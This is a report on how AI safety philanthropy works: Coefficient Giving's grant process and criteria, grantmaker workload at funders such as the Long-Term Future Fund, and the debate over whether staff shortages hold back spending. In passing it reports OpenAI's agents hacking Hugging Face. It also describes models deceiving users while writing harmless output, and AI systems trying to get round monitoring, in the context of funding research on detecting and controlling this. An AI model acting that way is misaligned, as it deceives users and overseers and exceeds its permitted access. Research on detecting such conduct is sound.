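# Grantmaker capacity and dependence on a few funders in AI safety

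## Who pays for AI safety work, and how is a grant decided?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing very large-scale harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals nobody gave them. AI companies pay their own staff to test models, train them to behave as intended and build safeguards around them. Governments write and enforce rules and run testing bodies, such as the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, expected the EU AI Office to become, in August 2026, the first regulator with binding powers over frontier AI. Philanthropy, the subject of this report, pays for much of the rest: non-profit research groups, university labs, think tanks, training programmes and some journalism.

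Cari Tuna, who runs the foundation Good Ventures with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, gave the usual argument for this third source of money in the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. She argued that companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable, but no comparable reasons to make sure people deploy it safely. Philanthropy can also pay outsiders to look into what companies do. In 2026 the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a technical lab partly funded by grants, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

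Company money and philanthropic money are becoming harder to tell apart. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, with no AI safety giving in 2025 and an expected $250 million in 2026. Some groups have several major funders. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

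### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its employees find, investigate and recommend grants, but most of the money they direct belongs to Good Ventures, which has no employees of its own. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*, its communications director writes that its people worked as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures for most of its history.

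The organisation turned towards other donors when it took its new name. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and more than $200 million of that came from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026). By subtraction, Good Ventures still supplied about four dollars in five.

Who makes the final decision on a grant has changed over the years. In 2013, when the staff still worked inside GiveWell, they assessed possible grants together with Good Ventures, which made the final decision, according to Open Philanthropy's early account. A later rule gave programme officers, the staff responsible for one area of giving, considerable discretion. For up to 40% of an officer's portfolio, Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive, only had to be able to easily imagine backing the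 grant if they knew more, even if the officer had not persuaded them. Up to another 10% needed only basic checks against risk to the organisation. Open Philanthropy's *Our Grantmaking So Far* now refers to "senior staff" instead of Tuna and Karnofsky.

The company that employs most of Coefficient Giving's staff generally does not pay grants itself. It sends a formal recommendation to an affiliated grantmaking body or an outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which houses a donor-advised fund (an account from which a charity makes payments on a donor's recommendation). The paying body then carries out legal checks and makes the final legal decision. In practice, Coefficient Giving's leadership almost always settles the matter earlier. Over 99.5% of the grants it has conditionally approved have received money, according to Coefficient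 Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone.

That figure shows that Good Ventures rarely, if ever, overturns a finished recommendation, but the foundation could still influence grants. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, and the amount the donor is willing to give sets the budget. Staff who know what a donor dislikes may also never write a recommendation that she would refuse, so the pass rate could be near 100% even without complete trust.

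### One application, from first form to payment

Coefficient Giving accepted applications to its request for proposals (RFP) on AI governance until 25 January 2026. An RFP is a public call that lists the work a funder wants to support. This one covered six subjects: technical governance mechanisms, government policy, the policies of frontier AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. A hypothetical applicant might be a small team at a think tank that wants $300,000 a year for two years to work out how AI companies should report dangerous incidents.

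Applicants first submit an expression of interest (EOI), a short form that the funder uses to decide whether to invite a full proposal. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the staff suggested that applicants who already had a plan spend no more than an hour on it. They aimed to answer within three weeks and expected to send most answers within one. They would usually give rejected applicants no feedback, because they wanted to spend their limited time on the most promising proposals.

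If the answer is yes, the team writes a full proposal, which Coefficient Giving expected to take two to six hours. Within another three weeks, the team learns whether a grant investigation will follow. If it does, a grantmaker, a person who investigates and recommends grants, discusses the proposal with the team. The team can clarify or change its plan, and the two sides agree on a budget. Across all of Coefficient Giving's causes, a typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes around 20 hours of the grantee's time. It covers the work, the case for its impact, the difficulties the team expects, and what the team would do with a larger or smaller sum.

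An investigator who still likes the project then writes up the case for it and sends it to a manager and senior leadership, who discuss it and decide, often within one to two weeks. The applicant normally has no part in this stage, so the people who approve the grant are weighing the investigator's account of the project, which may draw heavily on the applicant's account or hardly at all. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that it had simplified this step too, and that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the primary investigator (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

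In 2024 the median wait between formal approval and payment was 22 days for an American non-profit, 50 for an American university and 76 for a university abroad. If every stage took the upper end of its range, the think tank would wait between five and six months from first form to payment, not counting its own writing time. By default, it would owe no formal written report. The investigator would get in touch periodically, commonly every six months, and would review the project closely again if the grant came up for renewal.

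### What the assessors look for

Coefficient Giving described its assessment under the governance call as holistic and its list of considerations as incomplete. The list had six entries:

1. Theory of change: whether the project has a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe, and whether that strategy justifies the planned activities.
2. Track record: whether the applicant has managed similar projects well, or shows other signs of being able to.
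3. Strategic judgement: whether the applicant decides well under uncertainty or time pressure, reasons openly and keeps a sense of scale.
4. Project risks: whether the applicant has seen the important ways in which the project could fail or do harm, and can rank them.
5. Cost-effectiveness: whether the budget is reasonable, counting the time the project would take from other people.
6. Scale: a preference for first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year over one or two years, with renewal once there is evidence of success.

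Coefficient Giving judged EOIs mainly on the first three criteria. Two of those concern the applicant more than the project, and the other is the theory of change, which the assessor had to judge from a form that took about an hour to write. A known team with a good record can easily make its case at that length, but a stranger with an unusual idea will find it harder. Coefficient Giving only partly allowed for this, by considering research leaders without a track record if their project was particularly well-scoped and promising, and by suggesting that they name experienced advisers. It then assessed applicants who passed more closely on all six criteria.

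The 2025 technical safety RFP, issued in the organisation's last year as Open Philanthropy, followed the same general process with a different emphasis. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest and could expect an answer within two weeks. Those who passed this stage sent a full proposal covering their research plans, organisation, timeline and budget. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough for a decision. Larger grants needed more discussion, and staff aimed to decide within roughly two months of receiving the full proposal. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

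Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, chosen in consultation with technical advisers. Stars marked the funder's favourites, such as tests of whether monitoring can stop AI systems that try to get round human control, and daggers marked areas where proposals had to meet a higher standard, such as new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. For each area, staff set out eligibility criteria and what they looked for in a proposal. They also explained the dangers that had guided their choice of areas, and said that they might ask applicants to connect their proposals to those dangers.

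In the 2025 call, the grantmakers had done much of the reasoning about the theory of change themselves when they chose the topics, so an applicant who proposed a sound experiment in a starred area had less to argue. The drawback was that the topics reflected the grantmakers' own limits. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to rank the most important work. Berger reported that the technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million in total, and that the call helped it grow from $46 million the year before. The organisation also changed its approval process to let the team move faster.

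### Direct and indirect impact

An impact rationale, which funders often call a theory of change, is the applicant's written account of how the project would reduce risk from AI. The same research can support very different rationales.

Suppose a university group asks for two years of funding for a project in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The group wants to train probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to recognise when the model is about to deceive its user. The direct-impact rationale would be that most monitors read only what a model writes, and a capable model could write something harmless while working towards something else. The probes would catch some of what those monitors miss, and a company that installed them would stop some harmful actions in time.

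The group could also defend the project without relying on the probe. Its paper might persuade regulators that companies can monitor the inside of a model, and make it easier to require such monitoring. Its published code might bring more academics into the field, and its two doctoral students might go on to safety jobs. These are claims of indirect impact, meaning benefits that come from other people's later actions rather than from the research result itself.

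The line between direct and indirect benefits is a little blurred, since even an excellent probe does nothing until a developer installs it. Still, the two differ if the research fails. If the probe is useless on new models, the direct benefit is gone, but the students still have their training and the field still has its newcomers. Judging the two kinds of claim also takes different skills. A reviewer who knows machine learning can check the probe's false-alarm rate and ask how well it works on models outside the training set. To assess the indirect claims, a reviewer has to predict what regulators, academics and students will do, and what they would have done without the grant.

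Indirect impact is still as legitimate a reason to fund something as direct impact. The think tank's report on incident reporting cannot lower any risk until a company or legislature acts on it, so an honest rationale for funding it has to rest on indirect impact. In its governance RFP, Coefficient Giving suggested asking whether any of the most plausible outcomes of such research would have concrete implications for strategy or policy.

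The case for some of the grants the organisation is proudest of was also indirect. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. A funder that paid only for direct results would have had no reason to make this grant. MATS has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger picked this example because it went well, and the 80% figure does not show how many alumni would have entered the field anyway.

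### Passive and active grantmaking

Both RFPs are passive grantmaking, in which funders judge the proposals they receive. In active grantmaking, funders decide what work is missing, then find people to do it and fund them. Open calls are the best documented route to a grant, but not the usual one. Across its causes, Coefficient Giving's staff typically identify most grantees directly and only occasionally run open calls.

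In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker there, described three activities in its AI grantmaking. Staff assess incoming proposals and often reshape them. They renew earlier grants and are particularly interested in expanding the best performers. They also create new grantees by identifying a gap, recruiting a founder for a project that would fill it, and helping the founder start quickly. For example, he wanted to see a credible scorecard of AI companies.

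Funders take on the third activity, creating grantees, because applicants do not propose enough of the work funders want. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see, such as policy work in neglected countries and software for protecting AI models from theft. Creating a grantee takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application. Muehlhauser wrote that his team had to close the governance RFP to shift to this work, and the RFP's closing notice gives the same reason.

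The two styles of grantmaking partly overlap. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a training placement with Coefficient Giving's technical team, classes writing a section of a future RFP as passive grantmaking. Yet a call with 21 topics, some starred and some marked down, already steers what researchers propose. A funder can seek the proposals it wants through a public call or by privately approaching a possible founder, though the private approach is far more targeted.

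They differ more clearly in who reasons first about impact. In passive grantmaking, the applicant explains why the work matters and the grantmaker tests that reasoning. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker has usually decided that the work matters before there is an applicant, and still has to assess the founder and the plan. Such grants can be approved quickly. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation with him.

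Berger warned in his letter against going too far this way, because funders with a strategy can come to think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. A funder that backs whatever clears its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant, stays more open to what grantees know that it doesn't. But Berger also wrote that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants existed only because its staff had first recruited a founder or in effect incubated the organisation, and he expected different teams to balance the two approaches differently.

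## How many people decide, and how much attention does an application get?

AI safety funders use the same staff hours to recruit founders and judge incoming proposals, and until recently they had very few of those hours. The best figures come from the Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 and made small grants to individuals and new projects, mostly for work on AI risk in later years. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of charitable funds in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

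### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 to 2023

Asya Bergal joined the Long-Term Future Fund as a manager in June 2020 and became its chair in February 2021. When she stepped down, she published figures on its workload in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million.

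The staff had not grown to match. The fund had five managers when Bergal joined, and many who joined later soon left to focus on their main jobs. Managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, and Bergal suspected their hours were falling. The fund asked for at least five hours, but people worked less. EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh.

Bergal took a fair share of the blame herself. She had replaced three fixed application rounds a year with rolling applications. She still thought this had made the fund more useful, because it reached projects that no other funder would have seen. But part-time managers found it far harder to plan around hundreds of separate deadlines than around three busy fortnights a year. Then, in November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, collapsed. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose,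 and each decision mattered more because applicants had fewer other funders to turn to.

By default, one manager evaluated each application, and Bergal usually gave it a second look. She spent the most time reviewing applications that new managers had evaluated, so each departure added to her work. Managers rarely discussed grants with each other any more. In her words, the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

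The fund's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and its mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. The gap suggests that most applicants heard back within a month or so while a few waited much longer, though the two figures cover different periods and Bergal called the mean very unstable. She changed the application form to warn people that the fund might miss their deadline and to encourage anyone in a hurry to apply elsewhere as well.

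### About two hours per application

Bergal did not say how many managers the fund had in its busiest year, so any estimate of the time per application needs an assumption. Seven managers working five hours a week for 52 weeks would have had 1,820 hours, or about 2 hours for each of the 878 applications. At three hours a week they would have had 1.2 hours per application, and at ten they would have had 4.1. Those hours also had to cover deadlines, meetings and messages, so the time left for judging proposals was probably shorter. In 2020, five managers working five hours a week would have had about 6 hours per application.

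Managers did not spread this time evenly. Linchuan Zhang, who became a part-time guest manager in January 2022, wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022) that he would not have been surprised if the fund rejected more than half of its applications immediately because they had no plausible story about how they would improve the long-term future. If half of the 878 took ten minutes each, the other half got about 4 hours each. In that time, a manager could read a proposal properly, look at the applicant's earlier work, hold a call and write up a view, but would struggle to also test the central claim of a technical project.

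### Open Philanthropy's technical team, 2023 to 2025

Open Philanthropy had far more money and even fewer people to judge technical research. Ajeya Cotra began making grants there in November 2022, and in 2023 she was the only employee whose main job was funding technical safety research. She spent her first months working full-time on applicants who had lost funding when FTX collapsed. After that, she spent much of her time renewing existing grants and reviewing proposals referred by the organisation's advisers. She put off opening a public call because she could not have kept up with the applications.

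An average number of hours per application would be misleading, because many researchers had no way to apply. The largest funder gave no attention to an academic whom none of the advisers knew, however good the academic's idea was.

Cotra led the technical programme in 2024 and has since moved to METR, which tests what AI systems can do, according to METR's staff profile *Ajeya Cotra*. Jake Mendel, a programme officer on the team, wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that it had three grant investigators by late 2025. He expected it to make over $140 million in grants that year, or about $47 million per investigator. The final total was $157 million, or about $52 million per investigator.

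With more than 200 grants that year, each investigator averaged at least 67, or more than one a week. At 1,800 working hours a year, that leaves at most 27 hours per grant. Mendel spent most of his time getting better proposals by writing calls for them, pitching ideas to researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. If his colleagues did the same, they had fewer than 14 hours per grant for everything else, including assessing the proposals they rejected.

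These sums overstate the load because other people helped. On large grants, Mendel often judged the research while a generalist grantmaker checked things like whether the organisation had a healthy board. The team also has two programme directors, according to Coefficient Giving's staff profiles *Peter Favaloro* and *Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan*. If all this help was equivalent to another three full-time investigators, the figure falls to about $26 million each. But the team's headcount had tripled over the year, so it may have had fewer than three investigators for much of 2025.

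The table sets the two sums side by side.

| | Long-Term Future Fund, March 2022 to March 2023 | Technical AI safety team, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed staff time | 7 people at 5 hours a week: 1,820 hours | 3 people at 1,800 hours a year: 5,400 hours |
| Grants made | 263 | More than 200 |
| Money granted | $9.1 million | $157 million |
| Average grant | $35,000 | Under $800,000 |
| Staff hours per grant made | 7 | 27 at most |
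| Money granted per staff hour | $5,000 | $29,000 |

The part-time fund's managers spent fewer hours per grant than the professionals did, but almost six times as long per dollar, or about three times as long if the technical team actually had six people. Small grants take more time per dollar to judge because even a $35,000 request needs someone to read it and decide.

### Counting the whole field in 2026

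In March 2026, a grantmaker who had recently left Coefficient Giving estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. A mid-2026 survey of funders lists the equivalent of 70 full-time staff at Coefficient Giving alone.

The two figures mostly differ in whom they count. The March estimate covers only people who investigate and recommend grants. Adding programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raises it to between 70 and 90. The survey counts everyone at a funder who works on AI safety, and its entries for eleven funders add up to 109. Of the four members of Coefficient Giving's technical team whom MATS lists as mentors, two are programme officers, one is a chief of staff and one handles operations. If half of the 109 investigated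 grants, that would make about 55 investigators, which fits the March estimate. Half is a guess based on one small team, but any share between about 28% and 55% would also fit. Some of the gap may also be growth, since Coefficient Giving was hiring between the two counts.

If between 30 and 60 people direct the more than $1 billion expected for AI safety in 2026, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average. Coefficient Giving gave a lower figure in a job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026). It reported an average of more than $10 million a year for each grantmaker in its Global Catastrophic Risks division, which also covers biosecurity, and said that many move more than $50 million in their first year. Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker to move over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million.

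Funding has grown faster than staff. The division's programme staff doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

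In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving tried to catch up by recruiting more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists for five teams. At least three of the posts were not grantmaking jobs. The organisation moved the deadline from 17 to 24 May because too few people had applied, and Muehlhauser wrote that it routinely ended such rounds with fewer hires than planned. In its September update, Coefficient Giving did not say how many people it had hired in the spring, but it reported that it was still short of staff and had recruited Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. His new team was already advertising for its founding members in Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* (2026).

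Trainees provide some of the extra capacity. MATS fellows who join the technical team help lead grant investigations and have about as much freedom as a newly hired grantmaker.

### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

The Long-Term Future Fund announced in August 2026 that it would close. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, and almost a third of those grants came in the year from March 2022. EA Funds had already paused its grantmaking for two months in 2025, according to *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July* (2025).

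Parikh, its outgoing lead, explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). He and the other managers had other work that seemed more valuable, and the unusual grants he most wanted to make created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund. The fund had deliberately relied on part-time staff who spent most of their week running organisations or doing research, and he did not regard this as a mistake. He thought that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep knowledge of a subject unless they already have years of experience in it.

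About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and was hiring one full-time associate in August. It expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the new team declined to promise a response time until it was sure it could meet one, and planned to publish its first figures before the end of the year. EA Funds has also agreed to an outside evaluation in early 2027, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) by Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors on where to give.

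Two full-time people working 1,800 hours a year would have about twice as many hours as the seven part-time managers in the first calculation. With 878 applications a year, they could spend about 4 hours on each. But they would have less daily contact with the work they were judging than the old managers had.

### The case for deciding quickly

Zhang argued in 2022 that grantmakers should not spend much time on any one grant, which may justify spending only a couple of hours per application. He divided applications into good, bad and marginal, and argued that more investigation would not change the decision to fund the good ones or reject the bad ones. Some marginal projects might do either great good or great harm, but he thought most would do a modest amount of good, close to the funding bar. Investigating one of these for another day changes very little, since the worst outcome is that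 the fund backs something slightly below the bar or misses something slightly above it. More time is worthwhile only if the stakes are high and the investigation can settle the question, which he thought was rare.

A simple formula captures most of this. Another check is worth making if

p × G > h × v

where p is the chance that the check reverses the decision, G is the gain if it does, h is the number of hours it takes, and v is the value of an hour spent on something else. Suppose a manager could spend three more hours on a $35,000 application, and those hours would be worth $1,000 each elsewhere. If the project is close to the bar, reversing the decision might gain a tenth of the grant, or $3,500. With a one in ten chance of a reversal, the check is worth $350 and costs $3,000. If the project could do serious harm and stopping it would be worth $70,000, the same check is worth $7,000,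 and the manager should make it.

The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the size of the grant. With the same odds, three more hours on a project close to the bar are worthwhile if the grant is above $300,000. An hour is worth more at Coefficient Giving, because its staff allocate more money per hour. If it is worth six times as much, roughly the ratio in the table, the threshold rises to $1.8 million. Zhang's reasoning therefore still applies to the technical team's average grant of under $800,000, but not to its largest ones. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. On the same assumptions, a $160 million grant would justify more than 250 hours of extra checking. Coefficient Giving has nonetheless shortened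 its investigations and removed steps, especially for grants clearly above its bar. The formula leaves out the value of speed, and the organisation thinks that AI could transform the world within a few years.

Zhang's conclusion also rests on three claims about the grantmaker's situation:

- The best grants are far better than the marginal ones, even judged by what the grantmaker knows in advance.
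- Grantmakers are extremely busy.
- Time saved on evaluation can go to something better than more evaluation, such as finding new projects, advising the strongest grantees or designing a call.

The only evidence for the claim about the best grants is grantmakers' own impressions. One grantmaker Zhang quoted thought the top tenth of grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the bottom tenth. Nobody had followed up on the grants to measure this.

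That grantmakers are busy was plainly true of the fund in 2022, but it was partly a result of how the fund staffed itself. One reader asked the obvious question, why the managers were part-time if making more grants mattered so much. With more managers an hour would cost less, and more checks would pass the test. (Whether the fund could have found good managers is another matter.)

The claim about better uses of time is harder to dispute. In his work eliciting proposals, for example, Mendel once persuaded a researcher who had asked for $10,000 of computing time to adopt a much larger plan, and the resulting $1 million grant led to a start-up.

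Zhang applied the same reasoning to feedback. He liked giving it, but concluded that a detailed explanation rarely turns a rejected project into an excellent one, and that a rushed one can do harm if the applicant takes it too seriously. One commenter, whose team had spent about 50 hours on proposals and received four rejections without a reason, pointed out that a short explanation might have stopped them from reapplying or improved their next attempt, and that either would have saved the grantmakers time. If many applicants reapply without knowing why they were rejected, reviewing their applications could take up the time grantmakers save by not giving feedback.

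### When more checking would change the decision

Zhang's weakest claim is that further investigation rarely changes a decision. He said his lessons came mostly from senior grantmakers' advice and his own abstract reasoning, not from hard experience with his own grants. Other managers at the same fund gave accounts that do not fit his claim.

Bergal wrote in the comments on her post that evaluators she considered weaker sometimes wanted to reject a grant she thought would be very good, or missed something that made a proposal bad. She could not tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself. Parikh added that quite a few grants that seemed marginal to some managers seemed harmful to others, particularly the more experienced ones. If he was right, the high-stakes marginal cases that Zhang agreed deserved time were more common than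 Zhang thought.

Rebecca Kagan, another former manager, said the shortage of time made it harder for the fund to support new organisations with large budgets and unfamiliar ideas about how to reduce risk, because they took especially long to assess. The fund therefore tended to support individuals, often people its managers already knew. Kagan was speaking from memory, and nobody compared the fund's decisions with those it would have made with more time. Still, her account suggests that more time would have changed which kinds of project got money, as well as which marginal applications got through.

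A commenter suggested testing these quick judgements by giving several grantmakers the same random set of applications to judge independently. Zhang replied that the fund's managers already agreed about the best grants much more often than not. He thought this was partly because the fund tended to select people who reasoned in similar ways. Managers can also agree because they all overlook the same thing, so their agreement does not show that the judgements were right.

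The formula also fails when many grants rest on the same assumption. Suppose a fund makes 40 grants a year, of $35,000 each, to people retraining as safety researchers, and expects most of them to find jobs in the field. Three more hours on any one application would not be worth it. But a manager could spend 40 hours finding out what happened to last year's 40 grantees, at a cost of $40,000 by the earlier figures. If there were a one in ten chance that this led the fund to move the $1.4 million to something 50% better, the expected gain would be $70,000 in the first year alone.

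Zhang warned that his advice assumed that the grantmaker had good judgement and that the organisation was not badly wrong about its priorities. But he thought that spending longer on individual grants would not reveal either problem, and recommended careful study of past grants and broader research instead. A close look at one project can sometimes expose a bad assumption behind many others, though he is probably right that studying past grants works better. But that study takes time from the same busy people. Bergal's fund had already stopped requiring detailed public grant reports from its managers because they were overwhelmed with applications.

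## Is grantmaker time what holds the money back?

If grantmakers are this short of time, hiring more of them should get more money to good projects, as several current and former employees of Coefficient Giving argued in 2025 and 2026. Critics replied that the organisation could spend far more with its existing staff, or that the field lacks founders and projects more than it lacks grantmakers.

### The case from inside Coefficient Giving

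In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. When a strong candidate declines an offer, Coefficient Giving often hires nobody rather than a runner-up.

Julian Hazell, who made the March estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, wrote *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) just after spending two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. He regularly saw the team reject proposals that were plausibly above the funding bar, or leave them waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. The team also had promising ideas for new projects that it never seriously explored. Hazell did not say how many proposals this affected, and some would probably have fallen below the bar if the team had evaluated them properly.

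The closest thing to a measurement comes from Mendel's *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*. Mendel reported that the technical team had tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, and that the team thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If the team had already been funding nearly everything worth funding, the new people should have found mostly weaker projects, and impact per dollar should have fallen.

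One of Mendel's colleagues explained in a comment why it might not have. Mendel knew interpretability and theoretical research much better than the colleague did, so he could judge proposals in those areas faster, defend them internally and suggest better ones to applicants. On this account, a new grantmaker opens up a subject the team had neglected, where some of the best projects are still unfunded.

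However, the evidence for this is weak. The team was rating its own grants, and most were less than a year old, too early for much of the research to have produced results. Other things also changed in 2025, when the team opened its large public call and the organisation sped up its approvals. A funder that had decided to spend three times as much would also have hired more people and made more grants, so the same figures could appear even if staff time had never been the limit.

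All three men also had a stake in the argument. Muehlhauser and Mendel were advertising jobs on their own teams. Hazell was about to join another funder, the Astralis Foundation, and was urging readers to consider grantmaking as a career. They may still be right, and few other people can see which proposals go unread. In *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), the careers charity 80,000 Hours reported that other major funders had also said staff numbers limited their giving. But Coefficient Giving is the charity's main funder, and the article's author used to work there. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the public evidence on hiring, warned that its section on grantmakers relied heavily on posts by Coefficient Giving staff.

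### Five organisations that could use $10 million each

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Muehlhauser that he could immediately name five organisations able to make good use of an extra $10 million each. He named Palisade and Apollo (which study dangerous behaviour in AI systems), METR, MATS, and Tarbell (which supports journalism about AI). He had not thought hard about the list and offered it only as proof that such organisations exist.

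Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which moves millions of dollars by hiring people, sometimes including him, to recommend grants for a month or two. He argued that if such quick judgements work, Coefficient Giving should be able to make them too, and if they don't, the fund is doing harm and he should stop helping it. He could not see how the fund could be doing good while Coefficient Giving was desperate for grantmakers and these organisations still needed money.

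Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving rates highly might still have a funding gap:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more money, and staff cannot re-examine every grantee every few months.
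- It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion, and nobody will have time soon.

He added that in some cases Coefficient Giving might just have approved a large grant that Alexander hadn't heard about. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

More staff would help with the last two items on the list but not with the first two. An organisation looking for independent money needs another funder, and one below the bar needs a funder with a lower bar. This could also resolve Alexander's puzzle, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund may do good by supporting worthwhile projects below Coefficient Giving's bar or by giving grantees a second source of income. Muehlhauser also knew things about some of the fund's grantees that made him pessimistic, and he wondered whether evaluators with more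 time would have chosen them. He did not say which of his four reasons was the most common, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to staffing.

A rough calculation suggests that grantmaker time is only part of what holds the money back. If each of Alexander's five organisations needed 100 hours of investigation, all five would take 500 hours, less than a third of one grantmaker's year, and would absorb $50 million. A funder short of staff would investigate these first if its main aim were to move money. Muehlhauser said that most of the time his team gained from hiring would probably go to developing strategy and to active grantmaking. He mainly lacked people to create new organisations, which is work that moves money relatively slowly.

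The amount a funder gives also depends only loosely on how many staff it has. Coefficient Giving gave as much in one month of 2026 as in all of 2025, with far fewer than twelve times the staff, partly because some grants were so large. Its grant to Resolution was about as large as everything the technical team gave in 2025.

*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* (2026) argues that funders have been far too conservative over the past five years and should aim to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year in the next two to three years, partly by paying for AI systems to do safety research. Very large grants would let a small staff spend a lot of money, but a single misjudgement would waste much more of it.

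Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, Buhl, asked why Coefficient Giving should hire more people instead of investigating each grant less thoroughly. Hazell replied in June 2026 that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. So staff time limits how many grants a funder can make at a given standard of checking, but funders can change that standard.

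### Does the field already have enough grantmakers?

Marcus Abramovitch tested the claim of a shortage with a different calculation. He assumed that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and that about 50 were grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. He asked the AI model Claude for the average size of an organisation and got ten people, so each grantmaker would be responsible for only about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 also worked at companies or in government and needed no grants.

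A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as "cb" thought 1,400 was too low. cb also argued that the number of people already in the field was the wrong comparison, because grantmakers spend much of their time bringing in people who could work on AI safety if they had funding. Renewals also involve more than saying yes or no, since grantmakers advise grantees on strategy and help them find key staff. Abramovitch's average also fits the technical team badly, since the team's three or so investigators made more than 200 grants in 2025, many of them presumably to individuals and small academic groups.

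Abramovitch was not convinced, and one of his points still holds after these corrections. If creating good projects is harder than funding them, some talented grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves. Hazell partly agreed, writing in a footnote that founding and scaling ambitious organisations was probably even more neglected than grantmaking, and that the choice might be close for someone who could do either at a senior level.

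### Why funders do not simply hire

Alexander had earlier asked Hazell why charities short of grantmakers did not hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for them. Hazell's answer suggested that the charities lacked people with perhaps six or more years of experience. Alexander replied that job advertisements should say so, because otherwise thousands of people apply for jobs they have no chance of getting. For this reason, he had stopped urging friends to respond to such appeals.

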